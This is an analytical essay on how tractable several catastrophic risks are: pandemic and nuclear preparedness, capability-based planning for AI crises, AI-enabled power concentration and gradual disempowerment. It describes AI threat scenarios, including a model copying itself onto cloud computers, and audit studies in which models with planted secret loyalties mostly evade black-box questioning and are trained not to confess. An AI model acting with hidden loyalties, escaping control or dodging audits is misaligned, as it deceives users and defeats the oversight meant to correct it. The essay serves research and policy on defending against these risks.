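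Preparing for the wrong virus did matter, though. Officials believed that being ready for flu meant being ready for anything. A separate health service programme for rare, dangerous infections already used testing, contact tracing and isolation, but nobody had prepared to expand those systems for a pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024) adds that the government never properly tested the 2011 strategy. Senior health officials have since said they want flexible capabilities they can combine to suit whatever disease appears.

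We can't test how a better plan would have changed the pandemic, and Hallett concludes only that better preparation might have avoided some of the financial cost and human harm. Even a small saving would have paid for a lot of preparation. She reports an estimate that government spending because of COVID-19 will exceed £376 billion. If preparation would cut spending on that scale by 5%, and such a pandemic has a 2% chance each year, preparation is worth about £376 million a year, not counting any lives saved.

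### Limiting a nuclear war

Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, applies similar reasoning to nuclear war in *Philanthropy to the right of boom*. It divides projects by whether they take effect before or after the first use of a nuclear weapon, the "boom". The later projects include keeping a limited war from escalating, negotiating an end to the fighting, and storing food. Most of the possible harm would also occur after the first use. In a deliberately simple example, a terrorist attack with a nuclear weapon kills 100,000 people and an all-out war kills a billion, 10,000 times as many.

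Founders Pledge searched a database of grants and found that at most one-thirtieth of philanthropic money for nuclear issues went to this work, even counting doubtful cases. Ruhl told 80,000 Hours that the whole nuclear field could expect about $32 million a year after its largest funder, the MacArthur Foundation, withdrew. One-thirtieth of that is about $1 million.

The neglect is partly political. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Founders Pledge that people on the left don't want to admit that anyone could control a nuclear war, because doing so might justify new weapons, and that people on the right fear looking like Dr. Strangelove. Neither concern is evidence that the work would fail.

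Founders Pledge argues that nobody knows whether a nuclear war, once begun, could be kept from escalating, because there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Some funders may believe that it could not, but Founders Pledge says that limiting a war might even turn out to be easier than preventing one. This uncertainty is a good reason to fund research on escalation, but a weaker reason to fund a large programme. After a first strike, a few leaders would make the important decisions under extreme pressure, and a charity could hardly influence them. It would have to do its work years earlier, for example by helping governments set up hotlines.

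If the two kinds of work were equally important and tractable, and returns were logarithmic, a dollar would go about 29 times as far on work to the right of the boom. But the grants database leaves out government work, some of which is secret, and whatever governments would spend after a first strike. If they would spend $100 billion and the chance of a strike is 0.5% a year, their expected spending is $500 million a year, far more than philanthropists give. Money that arrives during a war can still buy food, but by then it is too late to do ten years of research on escalation, so the case for philanthropy is strongest for slow work that people can't improvise.

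Founders Pledge recommends "robust diversification", which means combining strategies that would fail for different reasons and favouring those that still work in the worst cases. Government planners have used a similar method for decades.

### Planning without ranking futures

Robust decision making is a way to choose a plan without first agreeing on which future is most likely. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions, not better predictions. Analysts test a proposed plan against many imagined futures, usually with a computer model. They work out what the futures where it fails have in common, revise the plan and test it again. They also choose signs to monitor so that people know when to change the plan. A robust plan does acceptably well in many futures, though it may not be the best in any of them.

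Suppose plan X does 100 units of good in one future and nothing in two others, while plan Y does 40 in all three. Someone maximising expected value would pick X if the first future has more than a 40% chance and Y if it has less. If experts' estimates of that chance run from 10% to 60%, they don't determine which plan to pick. A planner using the robust method might decide that 30 units is good enough and pick Y, because it does at least that much good in every future.

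The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise two challenges to this approach. First, it may seem sensible only because people rely on unstated probabilities. Anyone who thought the first future had a 90% chance would find Y a strange choice, so a planner who picks Y seems to be assuming a lower chance. Second, its defenders need to explain why planners should settle for a good enough result when they could look for the best plan that takes robustness into account.

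The method still guards against the obvious mistake of preparing only for the future at the top of a list. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The country's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which excludes many of the AI scenarios people worry about most.

### A pilot for AI crises

Armed forces and emergency agencies plan by imagining many different emergencies, listing what each would require them to do, and prioritising the abilities that several of them require. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to what governments would need in an AI crisis.

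The team chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI systems, power concentration, AI-assisted biological attacks or accidents, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class, they varied three features of the crisis, each with two possible values, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the $2^3=8$ combinations. They wanted variety, so they did not consider likelihood. When several scenarios fitted a combination, they chose the most severe.

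| Threat class | Features varied | Preparation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Concentrated or diffuse access; tangible or intangible harm; with or without AI that improves itself | 62% |
| Power concentration | Intended or not; legitimate use or not; human approval or autonomous action | 57% |
| Biological | Intended or not; legitimate use or not; concentrated or diffuse access | 38% |
| Cyber | Intended or not; concentrated or diffuse access; human approval or autonomous action | 36% |

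(The preparation gap is the difference between what the scenarios called for and what a competent government could improvise in time.)

Giving each feature only two values is crude, but finer descriptions quickly become unmanageable. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, describes a project whose 14 features produced more than 15 million combinations.

A capability in the pilot is something a government can do to a particular target, such as cutting off an AI system that people are already using. Raters put each capability through three yes-or-no gates for every scenario:

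- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because nothing realistic could replace it?

They then scored the measure's effectiveness from 1 (no noticeable difference) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis), and its side effects from 1 (requires only money and effort) to 3 (severe harm, such as harm that lasts years after the measure ends). They also rated each scenario's severity as national, globally catastrophic or existential.

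Governments have different aims, so the team proposed five rules for turning the ratings into priorities. Each rule ranks capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they pass a test.

| Rule | A capability passes in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Strict effectiveness | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
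| Misuse-averse | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Minimax | It helps at least partly and nothing could replace it |
| Worst-case insurance | It passes the minimax test and the scenario is existential |

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. The exception was strict effectiveness, a test that mobilising institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios. Cutting off deployed AI systems passed it in 32%, more than any other capability. It seems that coordination helps a little in almost every scenario, while containment makes a large difference in a few.

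In some loss-of-control scenarios, Mengesha and colleagues rated 12 of 13 capabilities as indispensable. If a government had all 12, and each had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only about 28%. A government that built six of them might gain nothing. In one power-concentration scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", no capability was indispensable and none would have changed the outcome. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) The team suggests that the list may lack the right capability, or that the problem may not be the kind of sudden crisis that emergency response can solve.

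### How much the pilot can prove

The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities they listed, none more than twice. They did the rating themselves, using scenarios they had chosen, and they call the results illustrative. With so few raters, the difference between a 57% gap and a 38% gap might come from how two people imagined the scenarios. The deployability gate also assumes a generic competent government, so the gaps don't measure how ready any particular country is.

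The finding about the AGI race is especially fragile. If each of the 52 unrated capabilities had an independent 5% chance of being indispensable in that race, there would be about a 93% chance that at least one was. Finding none among the first 13 is therefore very weak evidence that emergency planners can do nothing.

If the finding that most rules agree holds up in a larger study, a government could use it to start work before settling its attitude to risk. But the rules have most of their criteria in common, so some agreement was almost guaranteed. Four of the five require a capability to help at least partly, and one of those four applies the same test as another, but only to the seven existential scenarios. The pilot does show that five people can build a usable version of the method in a summer, and that filling in the rest mainly requires experts' time.

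### Counting scenarios and weighing them

Under the pilot's rules, a planner counts the scenarios in which a capability passes a test. Tractability weighting also factors in how much the capability helps and each scenario's probability and stakes. The two methods agree when one capability does at least as much good as another in every scenario for the same cost, but they can easily disagree otherwise.

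Suppose there are ten equally likely scenarios with equal stakes, and two measures that cost the same. Naming a lead agency raises the chance of a good ending by 1 percentage point in eight scenarios. A system for shutting down AI computing raises it by 10 points in the other two. The no-regret rule favours the lead agency, which passes in 80% of scenarios against 20%. But the expected gain is 0.8 points for the lead agency and 2 points for the shutdown system, so tractability weighting reverses the order. (The strict-effectiveness rule reverses it too, if only the larger effect counts as changing the course of the crisis.)

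The planner doesn't need exact probabilities to see this, because the shutdown system does more expected good as long as its two scenarios have a combined probability above about 9%. If every reasonable estimate is higher than that, refusing to use probabilities ignores useful information. If reasonable estimates run from 2% to 30%, the planner has reason to look for a plan that does tolerably well either way.

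Cost can change the answer again. If the shutdown system cost three times as much, the lead agency would do slightly more good per unit spent. The pilot's ratings don't include a budget, and Mengesha and colleagues say the ratings rank capabilities rather than allocate resources.

Counting scenarios also makes the result depend on which ones the planner happens to list. Twelve of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for national emergency planning were about terrorism, so counting them equally would treat terrorism as 80% of the problem. Sampling every combination of a few features makes this bias easier to see, but someone still chooses the features and the classes. Planners could therefore use the scenarios to find capabilities they had overlooked, then use rough ranges of probability, effect and cost to decide which to fund.

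### Spreading effort and weakening prevention

Funding prevention, response and resilience together can leave too little for any of them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend splitting money between the three only when the total budget is fairly large, because a small funder may spend everything it has before using up the best opportunities in one of them.

Fixed costs make this worse. Suppose each layer costs 2 units to set up, and halving the risk at that layer then costs 1 unit the first time, 2 the second and 4 the third. A funder with 3 units can halve the total risk by choosing one layer, but achieves nothing by giving each layer 1 unit. With 15 units, the funder can halve the risk twice at every layer, which cuts the total to 1/64. Spending all 15 on one layer would cut it only to 1/8. The objection is therefore a good reason for small funders to specialise, and for someone to check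 that they don't all choose the same layer.

Preparation may also make people less careful. Critics of civil defence argue that if a nuclear war seems survivable, leaders will be more willing to risk one. AI developers might likewise take more chances if they expect the government to contain a dangerous model. Founders Pledge answers that wars can start by accident, so the world needs some insurance anyway, and that civil defence could deter attackers by making the effects of an attack less certain. It accepts that the concern is valid and that more research could help settle it.

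The better preparation works, the more carelessness it would take to cancel its benefit. Suppose a crisis has a 20% chance of happening and a 50% chance of becoming a catastrophe if it does, so the overall chance of catastrophe is 10%. If preparation lowers the 50% to 40%, the overall chance falls to 8%, and the chance of a crisis would have to rise from 20% to 25% to cancel that gain. If preparation lowered the 50% only to 48%, a rise to about 21% would be enough. Weak preparation that inspires a lot of confidence is therefore the most dangerous kind. Britain may have had some of this problem in 2019, when many people believed it was one of the best-prepared countries in the world.

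### Emergency powers and the authority to act

The misuse-averse rule screens out only measures that would harm third parties when a government uses them as intended. It does not screen for emergency powers that leaders could turn on their rivals. The raters also had to assume a government acting in good faith when they decided at what point a capability would come into use. In a power-concentration scenario, the government may be the one taking power, so a capability could score well in the pilot and still be useful to a future autocrat.

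Refusing to plan for emergency powers doesn't keep leaders from using them. The 2011 influenza strategy had a strong presumption against legal coercion, but the government still imposed a lockdown, and nobody had properly worked out beforehand when one would be proportionate. Hallett accepts that a lockdown should be a last resort, but wants governments to decide in advance which coercive measures they might use and to be open about it. For AI, planners could start with measures that give nobody much new power, such as joint exercises and contact lists, and attach limits to anything stronger.

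The opposite danger is that people prepare carefully and then find that nobody has the authority to act. Mengesha and colleagues list several new laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents: the European Union's AI Act, whose reporting duty has applied since August 2026; a California law in force since January 2026; and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027. Each relies on the recipient of a report being able to trace the cause, contain the damage and repair it. The pilot's ratings don't test whether recipients can do this, because its raters judged each capability as if the ones that follow it were already in place. Detecting an escaped model could therefore score well even in a country where no official has the power to stop the model.

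No single organisation has authority over AI companies, cloud providers, power grids and government agencies together. Mengesha proposes a public registry where all of them would file plans for specified scenarios, including what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they would commit. They wouldn't have to agree on how likely each scenario is. Companies could be required to post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers occurred. But companies have reasons to resist, since vague promises leave them more freedom and a stronger negotiating position. Companies that slow down or keep staff on standby also bear the costs of being prepared, while the benefits are spread across society.

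Mengesha and colleagues recommend first naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking what contacts it already has with AI companies and allied regulators. Both steps would cost little. One of their examples would make a good first exercise. An unreleased AI model has copied itself onto computers rented from a cloud company, and officials have to say who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order the company to switch the machines off.

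## Is extreme concentration of power too hard to prevent?

Some people think society will prevent extreme power concentration without special effort, and others think nobody can prevent it. Rose Hadshar, the Forethought researcher who wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem, told the organization in an interview that she hears both objections, and half-joked that this suggests the truth is somewhere in the middle. Both objections could also be right about different parts of the scenario, since keeping several AI companies roughly level is a very different task from removing a ruler who commands an army of robots.

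### Three routes to concentrated power

The most dramatic route is to seize control of a government or another powerful institution. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and could fail if enough of them refused. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could insist that military AI systems obey him personally. The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to him while they appear to serve their users. A few people could also keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves.

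Seizing power might not take a large force. 80,000 Hours notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small groups can succeed if they keep everyone else from intervening.

A company or country could also become so rich that it had no need to seize power by force. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, so whoever controlled the AI that replaced it could earn trillions. If that actor started with 55% of the world economy and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would have 99% after about 19 years. It would have to give up some gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading, which makes this route less likely. Others would also have far more time to respond over those 19 years than they would during a coup.

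The last route is to interfere with people's ability to understand what is happening. AI companies could keep their best systems secret, AI advisers could favour the companies that built them, or events could move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing her work, Hadshar suggests that this route may have an early point of no return, because people who can't tell what is going on will probably fail to stop anything else. She also found surprisingly little analysis of how it would happen.

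The routes reinforce one another. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* describes the law, elections, spread-out wealth and access to the truth as checks on power, and says that losing one makes the others easier to erode. For instance, a court can order a company to stop, but the order is harder to enforce if the company provides most of the government's tax revenue and information.

### Why the result could last

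Rulers have lost power because they died, because their soldiers and officials deserted them, because workers went on strike, or because a rival state defeated them. Stead and Hobbs explain in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* how AI could weaken each of these limits. Loyal AI systems could replace the generals and ministers who might plot against a leader. Strikes would achieve little if nobody needed the workers' labour, and a growing lead in AI could leave rivals permanently unable to catch up.

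Even a ruler's death might not bring change. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could preserve a detailed statement of someone's values without error, and that institutions run by AI could keep pursuing those values for millions of years or longer. The argument is about technical feasibility, and is much less informative about whether anyone would get into a position to do this or would want to.

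### The case for giving up

The pessimistic argument starts with AI that can do AI research. The first project to build it could improve its systems much faster, while its rivals still depend on human researchers. Forethought points out that companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Once progress accelerates, a lead of a few months could mean a large gap in capability. The leader could then extend its advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them. At that point, outsiders would have no obvious way to force it to do anything.

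The people who stand to gain from concentrated power are also best placed to defeat safeguards against it. An executive could order the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors, without any human employee finding out. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of the measures it recommends.

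Both parts of the argument are plausible, but neither shows that prevention is hopeless today. The runaway lead is a forecast, and AI research might instead speed up only a little, or rivals might catch up quickly. 80,000 Hours thinks limiting power concentration may be very possible. The argument also starts from the point where one developer has an overwhelming lead, so we can learn little from it about what people can do before then.

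Most powerful people would also lose if one of their rivals took everything. Suppose ten leaders of roughly equal strength each have a 10% chance of ending up in sole control. If sole control is worth three times what a leader has now, and losing is worth nothing, the contest is worth on average only 0.3 times their present position, so all ten should support safeguards. But a leader with more than a one-in-three chance of winning does better by taking the gamble. A coalition is therefore easiest to form while nobody is clearly ahead. It also requires leaders to notice the danger in time, and Hadshar does not count on everyone becoming sensible.

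Safeguards can help even if a determined leader could remove them. Forethought suspects that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Suppose ten people will be in a position to seize power over the coming years. If each has a 5% chance of trying and succeeding, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. If safeguards deter all but the most determined, so that each person's chance falls to 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls below 10%. Some safeguards are also hard for one person to remove. A government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company by itself, and a company that stops sharing information will annoy other powerful people who relied on that information.

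### How much have people tried?

80,000 Hours knew in September 2025 of a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of extreme power concentration, not all of them full time, and of one public grant programme, worth $4 million. It concluded that too few people had tried anything for anyone to tell yet how tractable the problem was.

The programme matches the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, which offered up to $4 million. The institute reviewed applications in 2024 and has now allocated the money to 13 projects, including investigative journalism about AI companies and an index of how AI helps governments become more authoritarian.

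A second public call, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, closed on 2 July 2026. It covered twelve areas, from secret loyalties to autonomous weapons, and Longview expected typical grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million a year. Two grants at the top of that range would cost as much in a year as the whole earlier programme. Longview also offered to pay for people to retrain or move into the field.

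The number of people working on the problem has probably grown too, but there is no equally clear update. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, commenting on *New 80k problem profile*, hoped ten times as many people would be usefully working on it by 2027, and expected the first 50 to have a rough time because so much basic analysis was missing. In 2026, Stead and Hobbs still described the area as having relatively few organisations.

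This neglect could make up for a lot of difficulty, but only if the next person to work on the problem has something useful to do. That depends on which measures are available and when they could work.

### Before anyone has a large lead

At this stage, several companies have similar AI, governments still depend on human staff, and laws and contracts bind everyone. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that events in a world close to ours are probably easier to influence. Some new kind of organisation might seize power at the end of a long, messy process, and today's plans for protecting the US government might then be irrelevant.

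Law-following AI is one of the better-developed proposals. Developers would train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers and civil servants are supposed to, and independent groups would search for situations where the training fails. This could make it much harder for a head of state to cancel an election using a loyal AI bureaucracy. It would be especially useful to decide in advance what a military system should do if its commander's orders conflict with the law.

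Part of the difficulty is legal. Longview Philanthropy asks whether an AI system should refuse an order that looks valid but that a court would probably strike down, and what it should do about a lawful order that concentrates power. Some dangerous acts, such as giving a model a secret loyalty, may not be illegal, so developers would need to prohibit them separately. A leader who controls the legislature can also change the law. Law-following AI is therefore a much better defence against an abrupt illegal seizure of power than against a slow legal one, and it doesn't help if someone can secretly train a version that isn't made to follow the law.

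Whistleblower protection depends on having people inside who know about the plot. Suppose 100 employees would have to know, and each has a 3% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 95%. If AI has replaced all but five of them, the chance falls to 14%. Legal protection that raised each person's chance to 10% would increase that to 41%, but it would have no effect if no human employees were left. Forethought suggests that AI systems could alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. That might work against an executive who uses an ordinary model, but a model secretly loyal to the executive would presumably not report the request.

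These measures are inexpensive compared with the stakes, and governments can begin them through existing institutions. Their main weakness is that they work only if they last. A company may drop a voluntary rule just when it becomes inconvenient, so much of the work is writing such rules into contracts and laws early.

### While one group is ahead

Auditors can practise looking for secret loyalties now, but they will need the results most when one developer is ahead and can hide what it has done.

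Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well auditors can assess a model by questioning it without looking inside it. They gave three sizes of an open model a hidden loyalty to a politician. In certain circumstances the models encouraged users to commit extreme acts that would benefit the politician, but otherwise behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations meant to bring it out.

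The team then tried five methods of exposing it, including asking the model direct questions and writing the start of its answer. They varied how much the auditor knew, and at each level of knowledge they made 30 attempts with each method on each model, for 450 attempts per level.

| What the auditor knew | Attempts that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
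| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| The circumstances that bring out this loyalty | 0 of 450 |
| Who benefits from it, but not the circumstances | 21 of 450 |

A success rate of under 5% can still be useful because an auditor can ask many questions. Once the auditor knew whom to ask about, direct questioning alone exposed each of the three models at least three times in 30 attempts. This suggests that auditors could work through a list of likely beneficiaries, such as the company's chief executive and the head of state. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a loyalty to a specific person gives defenders a starting point.

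The difficulty is recognising a real success. Lamerton and Roger checked suspicious answers against a loyalty they already knew about, which a real auditor couldn't do. When they ran an automated audit with full knowledge of the loyalty, they found loyal-looking behaviour in 40–50% of conversations with the three trained models. But they also found it in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before its loyalty training. In three other versions of the middle-sized model, only two of 450 attempts succeeded, even when the auditor knew who benefited.

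Checking the training data worked much better. An AI monitor that read samples of the data could identify the examples that taught the loyalty even when they were a small share of the data, but its precision fell as they became rarer. Auditors' access may therefore matter more than their skill at questioning. Forethought recommends giving them the training data, the model's internals, and ideally the code and its full history of changes.

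Other experiments suggest that no single success rate will apply to all audits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI investigator with various tools on 56 models, each built to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. The best tools used other AI models to generate many different prompts. Results varied greatly with how the hidden behaviour was trained in, and models that were better trained not to confess were harder to audit.

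All these are research models, and the researchers planted the loyalties themselves. A company with a large lead might hide a loyalty far better, or might leave traces that auditors with good access could find easily. For now, the evidence favours using audits and strongly favours settling the terms of access early. The auditors promised under the White House accord would be much more useful against secret loyalties if they could inspect training data, and a developer with an overwhelming lead would have little reason to grant that access later.

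Sharing access to the leader's AI would reduce the lead itself. Forethought recommends that companies share planning and strategy tools widely, give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems, and keep military tools restricted, provided that several public bodies oversee their use. Employees and auditors should have access to AI that can do AI research, since otherwise they may not be able to detect what it has done. Hadshar also thinks courts, legislators and journalists should have excellent AI, so that the executive branch isn't the only part of government that does.

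This would be fairly easy to arrange while companies compete for customers, but a leader with no competitors has much less reason to share. It might still agree if it needs something from others, such as electricity, government contracts or chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Stead and Hobbs. Chip suppliers could therefore keep their bargaining power until the leader's own factories can replace them.

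### After a seizure

Some outcomes could still change after a seizure of power. 80,000 Hours points out that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so going from taking over one government to controlling the world could take a long time. Meanwhile, other countries may still have their own AI, chips and armies, and the new rulers may still need people to cooperate.

Measures that could help at this stage have to be in place before it begins. Forethought proposes that armies buy AI systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single supplier could take over all the systems, and that there be remote off-switches that work even if the AI doesn't obey. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in several democracies, which would leave some computing power outside a usurper's reach. Each measure could matter a good deal in the first days or months, when other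 forces are deciding whether to resist.

Once the rulers have replaced the army and the workforce and have no foreign rivals, hardly anything on the list would help, and the pessimists are probably right about this stage. The AGI race scenario in which the emergency-planning pilot found no useful capability may have been close to it.

### When prevention helps the wrong person

Several of these measures take power from one group by giving it to another. An audit that removes secret loyalties makes it harder for a company to stage a coup, but Hadshar notes that it might also remove a check on the government. A well-meaning company could, in principle, have used a secret loyalty to switch off its systems if a president misused them. Government oversight of AI companies shifts power to the government more directly.

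Suppose a company and a government each have a 4% chance of seizing power. Oversight that halves the company's chance but raises the government's to 5% lowers the total from 8% to 7%, so the added government risk cancels half the benefit. If oversight raised the government's chance above 6%, the total would rise. A planner should therefore judge oversight by its effect on the total risk, and pair new government powers with access for courts and opposition parties. Longview Philanthropy likewise warns applicants that tools for protecting models from tampering could help the state control how companies train them.

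Work on power concentration can also give people the idea of seizing power, or persuade them to do it before someone else does. Detailed public accounts of how to stage a coup carry the most risk, while work on transparency or auditing is harder to misuse. The choice of words may matter too. Hadshar first wrote her profile about AI-enabled coups, then broadened it to "extreme power concentration", partly because she wanted a duller, less contentious title. If one political party comes to see the subject as an attack on its side, it will be much harder to build the broad coalition that makes prevention plausible.

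These risks are a good reason to be selective about projects and staff. 80,000 Hours cites them when it advises most people to just keep the problem in mind for now. The risks are a weaker reason to avoid the subject, because people who want power can think of many of the same ideas without help.

### Trade-offs with other AI risks

Concentrating AI development could reduce some other risks. A single project would have no competitors to race against, so it could spend more time on safety, and it might more easily keep dangerous models away from terrorists and foreign spies. But nobody outside the project would have AI good enough to check its work. Forethought therefore advises against a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

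In a hypothetical case, merging all AI projects lowers the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI from 10% to 7% but raises the chance of extreme power concentration from 5% to 9%. The merger does slightly more harm than good if the two outcomes are equally bad, but is worth it if takeover is more than about 1.3 times as bad. So people who agree on every probability could still disagree about the policy. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether power concentration makes the other risks better or worse overall. The competition to become the single winner could itself make companies and governments more reckless.

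Many measures avoid this trade-off. Alignment audits help against both dangers. Better security concentrates power somewhat by slowing the spread of AI, but it also makes it harder for insiders to tamper with models, and 80,000 Hours expects the second effect to be larger. Sharing dangerous capabilities requires more care, since anyone given access could misuse them. A planner who is unsure how to compare the risks should probably start with audits and security, and be more careful about measures that reduce one risk by increasing another.

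### One scenario, several tractabilities

The chance of permanent power concentration can be calculated by multiplying three probabilities: that someone gains a large lead, that this lead results in a seizure of power, and that nobody can reverse the seizure. With invented figures of 40%, 25% and 80%, the result is 8%. Of three hypothetical programmes that cost the same, the early one makes a large lead slightly less likely. It also secures audits and shared access in advance, which lowers the chance that a lead results in a seizure.

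| When the programme starts | What it changes | Permanent concentration | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large lead | Lead: 40% to 38%; seizure: 25% to 22% | 6.7% | 1.3 |
| During a lead | Seizure: 25% to 24% | 7.7% | 0.32 |
| After a seizure | Irreversible: 80% to 79.9% | 7.99% | 0.01 |

The programmes remove about 0.55 points on average. A funder who rated the whole scenario by that average would underrate the early programme by a factor of more than two and overrate the late one by a factor of about 55.

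One advantage of waiting is that a funder pays for the later programmes only if they turn out to be necessary. There is a 40% chance that a lead appears and a 10% chance that a seizure happens. Per unit of expected cost, the early programme therefore removes about 1.3 points, the programme during a lead about 0.8, and the late programme about 0.1. The early programme still does about 13 times as much good for the money as the late one, but work during a lead is now a serious alternative, provided that someone has kept the people and legal powers it would need.

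The real figures could be quite different. Early work would look worse if voluntary rules rarely lasted until they were needed, and work during a lead would look better if leads turned out to be small and slow. Someone who calls the scenario intractable because they picture a single developer with overwhelmingly powerful AI is considering only the last row of the table.

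## Is gradual disempowerment too diffuse to influence?

Gradual disempowerment could result from many separate, sensible decisions to rely more on AI, without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the standard argument that this could happen, and adds that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

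People steer institutions deliberately by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for people may protect us even more than these actions do. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. It is hard to see how much depends on this need, because institutions in every society so far have had it.

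Suppose a government could save 10 units a year by ignoring what its citizens want, but discontented workers would then produce less, cutting revenue from taxes on their work by 30%. If those taxes bring in 60 units, ignoring citizens costs 18, so the government has good reason to listen. If AI does most of the work and the taxes bring in only 20, ignoring citizens costs 6, so the government would gain 4 by doing it, even with no change to the constitution or voting rights.

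Most people get the money they spend from work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, so companies mostly produce what people want. If AI replaces workers, people will have less to spend and companies will have less reason to serve them. Competition pushes companies to replace people with AI, because a company that requires human approval for its decisions will be slower than a rival that doesn't. People who expect AI to take over an occupation will also stop training for it, which speeds up the change.

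AI could also replace the soldiers, police and officials who can now refuse an order or apply a harsh law leniently. Kulveit and colleagues compare the resulting state to rentier states, which fund themselves with oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens.

Culture has had a different kind of protection, because ideas have always needed people to hold them. Beliefs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI systems that write, spread and respond to ideas could keep such beliefs alive without people. A small early example is Sydney, a volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, and those posts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make Llama 3.1, an unrelated model, behave similarly.

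The losses can also reinforce one another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people keep their standard of living but come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Meanwhile, companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on lobbying and advertising. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral starts in culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern everything else. Its main evidence is the political effect of social media algorithms. Researchers still dispute how large that effect was, so it is weak evidence that the spiral must start in culture.

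People might at first be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

The comparison with oil states is better evidence that citizens would lose influence than that they would lose income. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and adds that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments share a good deal of their oil money while allowing little political opposition. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. A state that needs its people less may therefore still serve them, especially if it has strong institutions before the change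 begins.

### Why it looks hard to stop

Suppose ten companies each gain 5 units by handing their main decisions to AI, and each handover does 8 units of harm, spread evenly across all ten. Any one company gains 4.2 units by going ahead, whatever the others do. But if all ten go ahead, each ends up 3 units worse off. This could happen even if every company fully understood the outcome in advance.

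An agreement could help, but only if enough companies join. If seven companies held back, each would give up 5 units and avoid 5.6, so the agreement would benefit them even if the other three did not join. With only six, each would avoid 4.8, so they would do better without it. In practice, companies outside the agreement would also take customers from those inside. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same problem between countries. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose citizens have the least influence.

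There may also be no clear moment to act, unlike in a coup, which soldiers, judges and voters can recognise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect small losses of control over military systems until they have already given up their authority.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Wars, shortages or a political backlash could slow AI down and give people time to respond. But unless people use that time to change laws or incentives, the same competition will resume when the interruption ends.

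### Is it a separate risk?

According to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, gradual disempowerment is the baseline outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, even if developers learn to align AI with its users. Some people doubt that it is a distinct danger.

One critic of the original argument thinks its convincing versions rely on either misaligned AI or a small group taking power. If AI systems faithfully invest people's money and governments tax AI companies, people could stay rich without working. They would own the AI systems that produce culture and could stop paying for culture that harmed them. Politicians and executives would also have strong incentives to notice that they were losing control and to correct their AI systems.

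Kulveit replied that this depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen if "aligned" means that AI systems do what their developers want and approve of, and settle conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He agrees that it could not happen if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. The critic accepted the first, more modest definition but still worried much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI systems, so the definition does not fully explain their disagreement.

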